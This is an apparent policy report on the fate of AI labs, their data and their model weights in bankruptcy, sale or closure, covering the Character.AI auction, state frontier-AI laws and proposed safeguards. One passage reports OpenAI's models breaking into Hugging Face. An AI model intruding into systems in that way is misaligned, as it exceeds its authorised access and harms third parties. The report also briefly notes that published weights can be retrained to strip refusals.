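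The company had records of about 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. People had talked to its "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company linked each chat to the user's profile and internet address and gave risk scores to users it flagged.

The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) gives the fullest official account of the objection. The states asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder and deny its breakup fee. They argued that any sale must exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and include conditions to protect users. They complained that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honor deletion requests, and could pass the data on without telling anyone.

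The states relied on a federal law that requires a company to get a parent's verified consent before it shares the personal details of a child under 13. Character.AI had also told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", so the states could treat a sale as deceptive. They also argued that nobody could transfer the platform without the safeguards that state consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require.

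Some of this overstates what the contract can do. If a state gives its residents the right to have a company delete their data, the buyer must respect that right whether or not the contract mentions it. The states' argument was stronger for residents without that right, because the privacy policy may be all that protects them.

The states are also in a stronger legal position than they were against 23andMe, which got around state consent laws by selling a subsidiary that held the data. Under Character.AI's asset purchase contract, the data would go directly to a different company. Walsh's decision does not bind a Delaware judge in any case.

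The coalition objected separately to Disney's license (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). A condition on the app's buyer would not bind Disney.

### Orders to destroy a model

The states' most far-reaching request was that Judge Shannon exclude any models trained on certain kinds of sensitive data, as well as the data itself. They cited two cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

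The first company, Everalbum, ran a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. A 2021 order required Everalbum to destroy the models and algorithms it had built with biometric information from the app. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar result with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app for children. The companies had to destroy specified data and any models or algorithms built using personal information that Kurbo had collected from children under 13.

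The reasoning is that deleting the data does not take away what a company gained from it. Even after the company erases a child's messages, a model trained on them keeps what it learned and can sometimes reproduce parts of them. Jones writes that European data protection authorities have also warned about this and have identified deleting the model as a possible remedy.

Character.AI acknowledges that it trains its models on users' interactions. According to the law firm FKKS, Kentucky alleges that the company went further by "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its model and hiding how it used children's data. To act on this allegation, a court would have to know which conversations the company had no right to use and which models it trained on them. The court may be able to learn the second, because, according to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that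 it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until someone has gone through those records.

The FTC orders are a weaker precedent than they look, though. Both companies agreed to destroy their models in settlements, so no judge had to decide whether the agency could force them to. The FTC had also investigated each company's conduct first. Judge Shannon has no finding that Character.AI collected the data illegally, and creditors would lose money if he removed the models from the sale. He seems unlikely to order their destruction at a two-day sale hearing.

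The states could try again after the sale, since even a free-and-clear order would probably leave the new owner liable for its own use of the models. An attorney general could then sue the owner and ask for the same remedy the FTC obtained.

### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to the company's December 2 statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, nearly two and a half times its opening offer. The buyer gets the brand, the website, the mobile apps and the AI models. Disney won its license for $20 million, and Immersive Holdings became the backup bidder for the app.

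The two winning bids total $44.7 million in cash. That is less than 2% of the $2.7 billion Google reportedly paid in 2024 for a license and to hire the founders, who took most of the company's value with them.

Neither sale is final. The court moved the sale hearing from December 3 and 4 to December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to close around December 31. Faisal (2026) reported on December 6, in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, that the court had not yet made its decision.

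### Did the buyer get the children's chats?

The company said it will not transfer under-18 users' accounts or the associated data to Smirks and Pangs. It also denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said adults' information would move with the app so that they could keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories.

Not all press reports match this. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) describes a deal covering 21 million accounts, but that is the number of US accounts in the states' filings, and it includes the 2.1 million registered to minors. If the company does what it announced, about 19 million US accounts will transfer.

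The exclusion is narrower than what the states asked for. They wanted to keep out chats that people wrote as minors. Someone who joined at 15 in 2023 is an adult now, and the company's promise about under-18 users may not cover their old conversations. It is also unclear whether the promise covers children who gave a false age when they signed up. The buyer is getting the models that the company may have trained on children's chats. The company also did not explain what would happen to the accounts left out of the sale.

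The concession probably cost little. If every account were worth the same, the minors' accounts would represent about $2.5 million of the cash price. They were almost certainly worth less, because in 2025 the company had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A buyer would have been paying for accounts that could not use the main product, and taking on their legal risk.

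The states asked for the exclusion on November 20, and the company announced it 12 days later. The timing suggests the states' pressure worked, but the ombudsman may have pressed for it too, and a careful buyer might have wanted it anyway.

### Demand by demand

The table compares what the states sought with the signed contract and with the position as it was known before the hearing. The judge's order could change any of it.

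| What the states sought | Contract of November 16 | Position on December 6 |
|---|---|---|
| An ombudsman to review the sale | Not a matter for the contract | Obtained |
| Rejection of the lead bidder | Named no parent or investors | Refused, but the judge made the company name the backer |
| Children's chats left out | Chats move without further consent | Company says under-18 accounts and their data stay out |
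| Other sensitive data left out | Chats move without further consent | Adults' chat histories still included |
| Models trained on that data left out | Models included | Models still included |
| A duty to follow the privacy policy and honor deletion requests | No such duty | Buyer "committed" to high standards in general terms |
| Limits on passing the data on | None | None announced |
| Safeguards under consumer and chatbot laws | Buyer commits to none | Undecided |

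The states did best on requests that required little of the buyer. They made no visible progress on the models, which the buyer needs to run the app.

### Why the company gave any ground

The judge had ruled against the states on the bidding rules and the lead bidder, so the company could have gone into the hearing without conceding anything, but it had some reasons to offer concessions.

Delay was one source of leverage for the states. The contract has a December 31 deadline for closing the sale, and the company is running a costly app in the meantime. If a dispute over children's data had held up the judge's decision by a month, the company could have lost its buyer. It therefore had reason to settle whether or not the states would have won.

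The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, will also have to deal with these officials after the sale, because it plans to run a consumer app in all the states that objected. An attorney general who loses in bankruptcy court can sue it under state law the week after the sale closes.

The states had little to fear if the sale failed. The app would most likely have closed, and the attorneys general had already told the court that its business model appeared to break their consumer laws. Unlike a government that fears a lab's collapse, they did not have to soften their demands. But they could not block the sale themselves, and they had no money to make their terms attractive to creditors.

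The backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, could still help the states. If the judge adds a duty that Smirks and Pangs rejects and that deal doesn't close, Immersive is entitled to buy the app. If Immersive had bid $30 million and would accept the duty, for example, the condition would cost creditors about $2 million rather than the whole sale. But Immersive's actual bid may be much lower, and it may also object to the duty.

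### What carries over to a frontier lab

The same attorneys general would probably get involved in a frontier lab's bankruptcy, and they could use many of the same tactics. If the lab had a popular chatbot, they could file a notice within two days, ask for an ombudsman and insist on knowing who was behind each bidder. They could expect to win protection for children's accounts, but those accounts would be a tiny part of what the lab had to sell.

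The states would have a much harder time addressing dangerous capabilities. In the Character.AI case, they could argue that selling a child's conversations was illegal. If a lab's model could help someone design a virus, the states would need a law that restricted the model's transfer or required the new owner to test it. Without one, they would be asking a bankruptcy judge to invent a safety rule at the creditors' expense. They might also have less political support, because attorneys general from both parties readily agree about children and chatbots but have less experience with biological weapons.

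The remedy of destroying a model does not fit this danger either. The FTC used it because companies had built models from data they had no right to use, so it would apply to a harmless model built that way but not to a dangerous model trained only on lawful data.

It could still give the states leverage in negotiations. Suppose the hypothetical lab with weights worth $2 billion had trained them partly on children's conversations without valid consent. Orders like the one against Kurbo cover any model built using such data, so read literally, they could apply to the entire model even if only a small amount was used. A judge would be very reluctant to go that far. But if the states had a 5% chance of getting the weights excluded from the sale, creditors would face an expected loss of $100 million. They would do better to accept a testing requirement that lowered the sale price by $50 million.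 The states would have to trade a privacy claim for a safety condition, and children's advocates might reasonably object.

Excluding the model from the sale without destroying it could make matters worse. The weights would stay with a bankrupt company that had few staff left to guard them, instead of going to a buyer with a security team.

According to the Illinois Attorney General, the states also complained in their filing that Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures and legal risks that it had not shared with the court, the states or its users. Bidders for a frontier lab would want to see its test results for dangerous capabilities, its record of incidents and any evidence that someone had stolen its weights. A public agency could ask the judge for the same access, under the same confidentiality rules, in the first week of the case. That would cost creditors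 almost nothing, and the agency would not have to prove that the lab had broken any law.

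## What happens when a lab simply closes?

The states could contest Character.AI's sale because the company filed in open court, where anyone could read the dates and documents. A lab can also close with much less publicity, and officials may find out only after its staff have left and someone has sold or copied its weights.

### Four quiet ways to stop

The quietest option is for a lab to shrink by cancelling its next training run, laying off researchers and relying on income from its existing products. Character.AI did much of this after its deal with Google. A private company does not have to announce such a decision. It may also have fewer legal duties if its revenue falls below the threshold in California's frontier AI law, even if it still holds very capable models.

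Dissolution suits a lab that can pay its debts. In Delaware, where many US startups incorporate, the board and a majority of shareholders vote to dissolve, and the company files a certificate with the state. It continues to exist for three more years to settle lawsuits and pay creditors, and it must set aside money for foreseeable claims.

A lab that cannot pay everyone can use an assignment for the benefit of creditors. It transfers all its property to an assignee, usually a specialist firm chosen by the lab's board, which sells the property and divides the proceeds among creditors. In California, this can be done without a court. The assignee often finds a buyer beforehand and sells on the first day, so creditors may be notified only after the model weights have been sold. The privacy ombudsman provided for in bankruptcy law has no role in the sale.

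Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code covers liquidation. A trustee replaces the managers and sells what the company owns, and the business normally stops at once. Creditors who distrust a quiet closure can force a company into Chapter 7. This usually takes three creditors with undisputed claims totaling about $21,000. A former executive and two contractors did this to Survey Health, a health technology company, according to Law360's *AI Healthcare Co. Pushed Into Ch. 7 Amid Ex-Exec Dispute*.

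| Route | Who must hear of it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Workers and labor officials, if the layoffs are large | Often only a layoff notice |
| Dissolution | Shareholders, and creditors if the company wants better protection from late claims | A short certificate with names and dates |
| Assignment | Creditors and shareholders, within 30 days in California | Possibly nothing in California, an inventory filed in court in Delaware |
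| Chapter 7 | Every known creditor | Lists of debts, property and recent payments, and requests to approve sales |

None of these routes requires a lab to tell an AI safety agency what will happen to its models. The government may first learn of a closure through a labor department, because federal law generally requires companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a closure or mass layoff. The notice can be shorter if a company, like many distressed labs, is still looking for money and reasonably fears that the news would scare off investors.

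News of a closure can also come out by accident. In November 2026, Sama, which had labeled data for Meta and OpenAI, was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors seen by *TIME* (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

### How Builder.ai ran out of money

The best-documented liquidation of an AI company is that of Builder.ai, a British firm that sold app-building services marketed as AI. Its collapse shows how quickly a lender can put a company out of business, but it offers little evidence about dangerous models because Builder.ai was not a frontier lab.

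Investors once valued Builder.ai at about $1.5 billion. In 2024 it sought an emergency loan and told lenders to expect $220 million in sales that year. Actual sales were about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). Manpreet Ratia, who took over as chief executive in early 2025, found $7 million in cash and raised another $75 million from shareholders, The Stack reported.

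Viola Credit, which had lent Builder.ai $50 million, seized $37 million from its accounts and left it with $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). Creditors then took the remaining funds from an account in Singapore while Ratia was trying to pay his American and British staff. He announced the coming bankruptcy on May 20, and the company's Chapter 7 filing in Delaware is dated June 2, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). A government that first heard of the trouble on May 20 would have had 13 days to offer a rescue to a company with almost no cash.

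Builder.ai's wealthy backers and suppliers did not save it. Microsoft and the Qatar Investment Authority had invested in the company, and it also reportedly owed $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft. As creditors, Amazon and Microsoft had an interest in its survival, but they may have concluded that a business whose sales were a quarter of its forecast was not worth saving.

The court filing made some of this public, but only imprecisely. *AI Coding App Co. Hits Ch. 7 After Legal Challenges* (Zigterman, 2025) reports liabilities of more than $50 million, although the two supplier debts alone came to $115 million. Debtors only have to give a broad range of liabilities in a bankruptcy petition, and other companies in the group may have owed part of the supplier debts. US prosecutors got more information by ordering Builder.ai to hand over financial statements and customer records,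 according to eWeek.

### Where the people, chips and weights go

Researchers usually leave first, often for a competitor. When Relay, an automation startup, closed in August 2026, its staff joined Google's Chrome team. *Кладовище штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) attributes the closure to OpenAI, Google and other large platforms building similar features into their own products. Rented chips go back to the cloud company, which leases them to the next customer. In a boom, that customer may well be another lab, so a closure shifts research and computing elsewhere more than it reduces them.

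The weights are harder to track. A lab can delete them, but besides the backups and the cloud company's copies, there may be copies on test servers and in versions built for particular customers. The engineers who know where all the copies are will be among the first to find new jobs.

The lab might instead store the weights in case someone wants them later. Some customers may already have a right to a copy. Baker Donelson advises companies that depend on an AI supplier to consider weight escrow, in which a third party holds the weights and releases them if the supplier becomes insolvent. This is sensible for a hospital that has built a system on the lab's model, but it also means that when a lab fails, its weights could automatically go to several customers whose security may be much worse than the lab's.

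The government may not learn of a private sale. A $100 million purchase of the weights would fall below the merger-filing threshold. CFIUS might lack authority over a foreign buyer, because it reviews investments in US businesses, and a set of files without staff or customers may not count as one. The Trump administration has said it will not enforce the Biden-era export rule on weights. A buyer might therefore take a fairly capable model abroad without government approval, unless another export control or sanction applied.

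Finally, the lab can publish the weights. Founders may want their work to outlive the company, and researchers may believe in open models. If the lab is insolvent, creditors could sue over the gift of a valuable asset, but a court could award them only money.

Publishing a model's weights is permanent because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own hardware, with no connection the lab could cut off. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this achieved little because people had already passed them on.

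Publishing a defunct lab's model adds little danger if free models already match it. But if the model is near the frontier and good at finding software flaws, publishing it could do more harm than anything the lab did while it was operating.

### Who guards the weights?

Someone is always legally in charge of the lab's property: the directors in a dissolution, the assignee in an assignment, and the trustee in Chapter 7. But a liquidator's main job is to raise money for creditors, and few liquidators are likely to have kept a large model secure before.

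Creditors have little reason to pay to secure the weights once nobody wants to buy them. If secure storage and two engineers cost $150,000 a month, a trustee would struggle to justify the expense. Chapter 7 also lets a trustee abandon property that is worthless or burdensome.

The Supreme Court limited that power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986). The trustee of a bankrupt oil processor had abandoned a New York site that held contaminated waste oil, removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. The Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. A state could make the same argument about dangerous model weights if it had a law that covered them.

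Even a fully staffed lab can miss an intrusion. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A closed lab would avoid this problem because it no longer runs large numbers of AI agents, but a trustee with no engineers would probably be even slower to notice a stolen copy of a model.

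A government could fix much of this cheaply. At the hypothetical price above, a year of guarded storage would cost it $1.8 million. It could instead pay for a few weeks of work to find and delete every copy of the model. Deletion would be safer for most models, but investigators may need a copy as evidence, and a court may order the lab to keep one.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to give up the race in certain circumstances, even if it is healthy. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to later agreements and did not say who would judge whether a rival qualified.

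It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the terms for OpenAI's restructuring, says the company "will publish" the charter as the principles it will use. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a renewed commitment and quotes a lawyer for Delaware's attorney general who called the charter a key concession. But the group says the promise is not legally binding because it is missing from the certificate of incorporation.

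Then, in April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that mention neither the charter nor the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The old charter was still on the company's website in late June, and in September Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm the promise and explain how it would keep it. The promise seems to remain only as text on the website, with no public sign of a plan to carry it out.

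OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a rival and help it instead would be of little use in a financial crisis, because the rival's progress triggers it, not OpenAI's finances. If OpenAI were insolvent, its creditors would object to giving a competitor free help, and an agreement between two leading labs to stop competing would draw antitrust scrutiny.

Other terms in the memorandum might help more. OpenAI's nonprofit must approve any sale of material assets, and must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Neither term clearly covers a closure in which the staff leave and nobody buys the company. The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a model's release, which could matter if managers wanted to publish the weights before leaving. Its chair has testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice. But its members are part-time,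 and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of dedicated staff to support them.

### Does the government lose anything?

The government cannot impose conditions on a closed lab, but the lab also trains no new models, so conditions may be unnecessary. If the lab was careless, closure removes a risk that a rescue would have prolonged with public money. If it was more careful than its rivals, its researchers may move to labs with weaker rules.

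Owners could also use the threat of closure to resist conditions. In the earlier example, closing made sense for them only if the conditions cost more than $11 billion. If the lab owned its chips, liquidation might bring in more during a boom. If the owners received $3 billion from liquidation instead of $1 billion, they would accept at most $9 billion in conditions, and splitting that amount equally would give the government $4.5 billion instead of $5.5 billion.

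The larger loss may be the safety staff's knowledge of which dangerous abilities their tests found, which safeguards failed and which incidents never became public. After a closure the staff scatter, often still bound by confidentiality agreements, and a liquidator may delete the records to save on storage costs. An agency could ask for the test results before the lab closes, or hire some of the people who produced them. Managers who fear lawsuits might refuse to hand over incident reports, but they would have less reason to withhold the results of routine tests.

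Fear of what will happen to a lab's weights if it closes can weaken a government's bargaining position, as can any other fear of a collapse. The government would have less to fear from a closure if it had the legal power to take the weights and a secure place to store them.

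## Which public powers survive a private deal, and could new ones restore what is lost?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on the most capable AI models, and these laws apply whether or not a lab takes public money. But they mostly put duties on the company that trained a model, so a sale can leave the model with an owner that has few or no duties.

### Laws that bind the developer

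California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers are "large" if they and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

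SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to comply with that framework. The law does not require outside testing, but a lab that promises it in its framework is legally required to carry it out. The lab can withdraw the promise by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

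The law's definitions have no clause about selling a model. Buying and running a model does not make a company a frontier developer, because the company has not trained it. Fine-tuning the model probably would not either, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that "affiliates" could include major investors, so an investor's revenue might push a small lab over the $500 million line even if the investor doesn't buy the lab. But the law defines affiliates by control, so a minority investor with few rights would probably not count.

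New York came closer to making the duty follow the model. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that replaced its text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table compares the bill legislators passed (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with the amendment (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

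| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of all rights in a model | Becomes the responsible developer | No such rule |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Stolen weights | Reportable if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10m, then $30m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

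The amendment did add a useful rule requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office and renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. A private company has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, so the office would learn about a Gulf fund with a 6% stake. But the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

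Illinois went further on checking compliance. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires annual independent audits, unlike California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in 2028 and check whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework. Auditors can see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The definition of a developer again depends on training, so a buyer that has never trained a frontier model would not need an audit.

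Low penalties limit what these laws can achieve. In the earlier bargaining example, outside testing cost the owners $200 million. A lab that skipped it in New York would risk embarrassment and a $1 million penalty for a first violation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the general approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

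Congress might also override state AI laws. A House draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026). A power to block releases would give the government more leverage than anything in the three state laws, especially if it applied to whoever owned the model. Neither draft appears to have become law.

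### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with at least 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office would get full enforcement powers, including fines and recall orders, on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

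The provider is normally the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the one-third threshold as an "indicative criterion", so the AI Office may have some room to depart from it.

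If a lab trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a company that licensed the model could add almost 10^25 operations of its own and still not count as a provider under that test. That is about as much computation as it takes to train a systemic-risk model from scratch.

An outright buyer is harder to classify. The guidelines' main examples cover consortia, hosting sites and companies that modify models, but not companies that buy a finished model out of bankruptcy. If the buyer sold the model in Europe under its own name, the AI Office would probably treat the buyer as the provider, but the buyer could argue that it did not develop the model.

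### What Delaware and California got from OpenAI

State officials obtained much more specific terms from OpenAI in 2025, when the company needed their agreement to restructure. They offered no money. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the signed memorandum with the California Attorney General include these commitments:

- When directors of OpenAI's for-profit business decide on safety and security, they may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
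- The nonprofit's safety committee has an effective right of approval over the business's safety-related actions. Its power to halt a release applies even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board but can observe its meetings and receives the same information as directors.
- Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and the nonprofit must pay reasonable costs for experts who help the office review a change of control.

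Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arises. Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted one critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

A new owner would inherit some of these terms at first. The rule that directors consider only the mission is in the business's certificate of incorporation, so it would stay in force after a purchase of the shares until someone amended the certificate. But the nonprofit's main powers last only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board can give them up. Almost any buyer would make that a condition of the purchase.

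California's memorandum applies only to the nonprofit and the attorney general, and it has no clause binding a successor. The required notice of a change of control is 21 days, although the notice does not count as filed until it is complete. Microsoft's deal with Inflection took only three days less than that, 18 days, to go from a letter of intent to a public announcement. The memorandum does not let the attorney general veto a sale, so the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to stop it.

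The terms are weakest in bankruptcy. A buyer of OpenAI's assets would not take on its certificate of incorporation. A judge can also approve an asset sale over a shareholder's objection, so the nonprofit's right to approve sales might not stop one.

### The government as a customer

A government can also write safety terms into its contracts to buy AI services. US procurement law gives it some protection if the supplier changes. If a contractor sells the part of its business doing the work, the contract transfers to the buyer only if the agency agrees to accept the new company, a step called novation. The agency can ask for concessions before it agrees. But a purchase of the contractor's shares needs no novation, because the contracting company stays the same.

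A federal contract would have to be large to give the government leverage over most labs. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. By March 2026 the company's annualized revenue was approaching $20 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026). Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount in one year, it would have supplied only about 1% of that revenue. A small lab with few other customers would be easier to influence, and a large technology company that sells cloud services across the government might be too. If such a company bought a distressed lab, the government's power as a customer could therefore increase.

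The government can use that power to weaken safety conditions as well as to obtain them. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were split.

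The Pentagon's defenders argued that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. Whatever the merits of that argument, a large customer was punishing a lab for keeping restrictions the lab considered essential, and a lab short of cash might have given in.

### One promise, five exits

Suppose that in February 2027 a lab runs short of cash and takes one of the five private exits. It earned $600 million in 2026 and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It has promised outside testing of every new model, both in the framework it published under California law and in a contract with a federal agency. The table shows the status of each promise the day after the exit.

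| Exit | Contract with the agency | Published framework | Who decides on testing the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the whole company | Still binds the lab | Still binds the lab, but the new owner can rewrite it | The buyer |
| License-and-hire deal | Binds the remaining company | Binds the remaining company | The buyer, under its own framework if it has one |
| Sovereign investment | Still binds the lab | Still binds the lab | The lab |
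| Chapter 11 asset sale | The lab can reject it | Does not pass to the buyer | The buyer |
| Closure | Binds a company that trains nothing | Binds a company that trains nothing | The researchers' new employers |

Officials may worry most about foreign money, but a sovereign investment disturbs the lab's existing duties least, because the lab carries on as before.

After an outright sale, the lab is a subsidiary and both promises still bind it. But the buyer could move the researchers to another division and train the next model there. The buyer's framework would then apply, and it might include fewer commitments on outside testing.

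A license-and-hire deal has a similar effect but also gradually reduces the old lab's duties. If the old lab earns only $50 million in 2027, California will no longer count it as a large developer in 2028 or require it to have a framework. It will still have to report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models.

In a Chapter 11 sale, whether the California, New York and Illinois frontier-AI laws still apply depends largely on the buyer. A technology giant that already trains frontier models has its own framework. A business-software company that has never trained one could run the lab's model the day after the sale without becoming a frontier developer under any of the three laws. New York might still argue that such a buyer is liable, because its penalty for running a model without a disclosure statement applies to "any person", although only large frontier developers have a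 duty to file one.

If the lab closes, it will have no new models to test. The remaining danger is theft of the existing weights. California requires theft to be reported only if it leads to death or injury, so a trustee who discovered a stolen copy before anyone had misused it would not have to tell the state.

### An earlier warning

Officials could recover some leverage by learning about trouble sooner. A law could require a frontier lab to notify an agency, in confidence, when its cash would cover less than six months of spending. Similarly, England's care regulator monitors the finances of the largest care-home and home-care companies and warns local councils if one is likely to fail and stop providing care.

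Six months would give officials time to design a rescue, arrange for evaluators and locate the model weights. That would help the government make an offer before a rival deal closed, but it would not make a lab's owners willing to accept tougher terms.

If a lab's distress notice leaks, many researchers and customers will leave, and the notice could cause the failure it was supposed to prevent. A trigger based on cash would also miss many important deals, because Inflection and Adept had not run out of money and Groq was healthy. A second trigger could be an agreement that moves, say, a third of a lab's research staff to another company. No prominent AI bill seems to contain either trigger.

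### Consent to a new owner

A stronger rule would require government consent before anyone took control of a frontier lab. The United States already has such a rule for nuclear reactors. Nobody can transfer a reactor's license, even indirectly by selling the company that holds it, unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees in writing. A new AI regulator could hold the same power over labs. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes creating an agency to regulate AI, along with utility-style regulation for large digital companies.

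A consent requirement would give officials far more leverage than merger review does, because they could refuse on safety grounds. In the earlier merger example, a giant valued a lab at $9 billion, while its assets would fetch $500 million in liquidation. A refusal would cost the buyer, the owners and the creditors a combined $8.5 billion, so they might accept conditions costing nearly that much. In the competition case, the giant would concede at most $2 billion.

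Investors would dislike uncertainty about whether officials will block a sale more than known conditions on it. If they see a 30% chance that a new lab will eventually sell for $7 billion, a known condition that would cost the owners $500 million takes $150 million off the expected value of their investment. A 20% risk that officials block the sale and leave the owners with $1 billion takes off $360 million. Publishing the conditions in advance, and letting officials block a sale only if the buyer rejects them, would reduce that loss.

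A consent power is also easy to misuse. A president could approve a friend's bid and reject a critic's, or ask for something unrelated to safety in return for approval. Written standards, published reasons and a right to appeal would help, but an appeal takes time that a failing lab may not have. The power would need to cover license-and-hire deals explicitly, or more buyers would use them to avoid needing consent.

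### Planning for closure

US law requires the largest banks to write plans, often called living wills, for their own orderly failure. If regulators find a plan inadequate, they can order changes and eventually impose tougher financial requirements. A frontier lab's plan could list every copy of its weights, name the engineers who would stay to secure or delete them, and set aside money to pay those engineers. It could also arrange for an agency to receive the lab's safety test results.

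Such a plan would improve the government's bargaining position by reducing how much it expects to lose from a collapse. In the earlier example, a government that expected to lose $3 billion from a collapse obtained conditions worth $4 billion from a lab with no private offer. If a good plan reduced the expected loss to $1 billion, an equal split would give the government conditions worth $5 billion.

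Banks' plans for their own failure have a mixed record. Credit Suisse had one, but when the bank was failing in March 2023, Swiss officials arranged a hurried sale to UBS instead of using it. A lab's plan could go out of date faster than a bank's, since a new model or cloud contract might change where the weights are. The paperwork would also be a bigger burden for a lab with 50 employees than for Google. A rule that covered only models above a certain capability would spare most small labs.

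### Duties that pass to the buyer

The simplest fix may be to restore a clause that New York removed from the bill Senator Andrew Gounardes and his colleagues introduced. Under that clause, a company that acquired full rights to a frontier model would have become its responsible developer. A bankruptcy buyer with no frontier model of its own would have had to write a safety protocol before deploying the one it bought. Unlike a contractual duty, this duty would survive the bankruptcy.

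The old clause applied only if the seller kept none of its rights, so a nonexclusive license would have left the duty with a company that had lost its researchers. A better clause would cover anyone who deploys a frontier model commercially, even if someone else trained it, and keep the original developer responsible for its own conduct.

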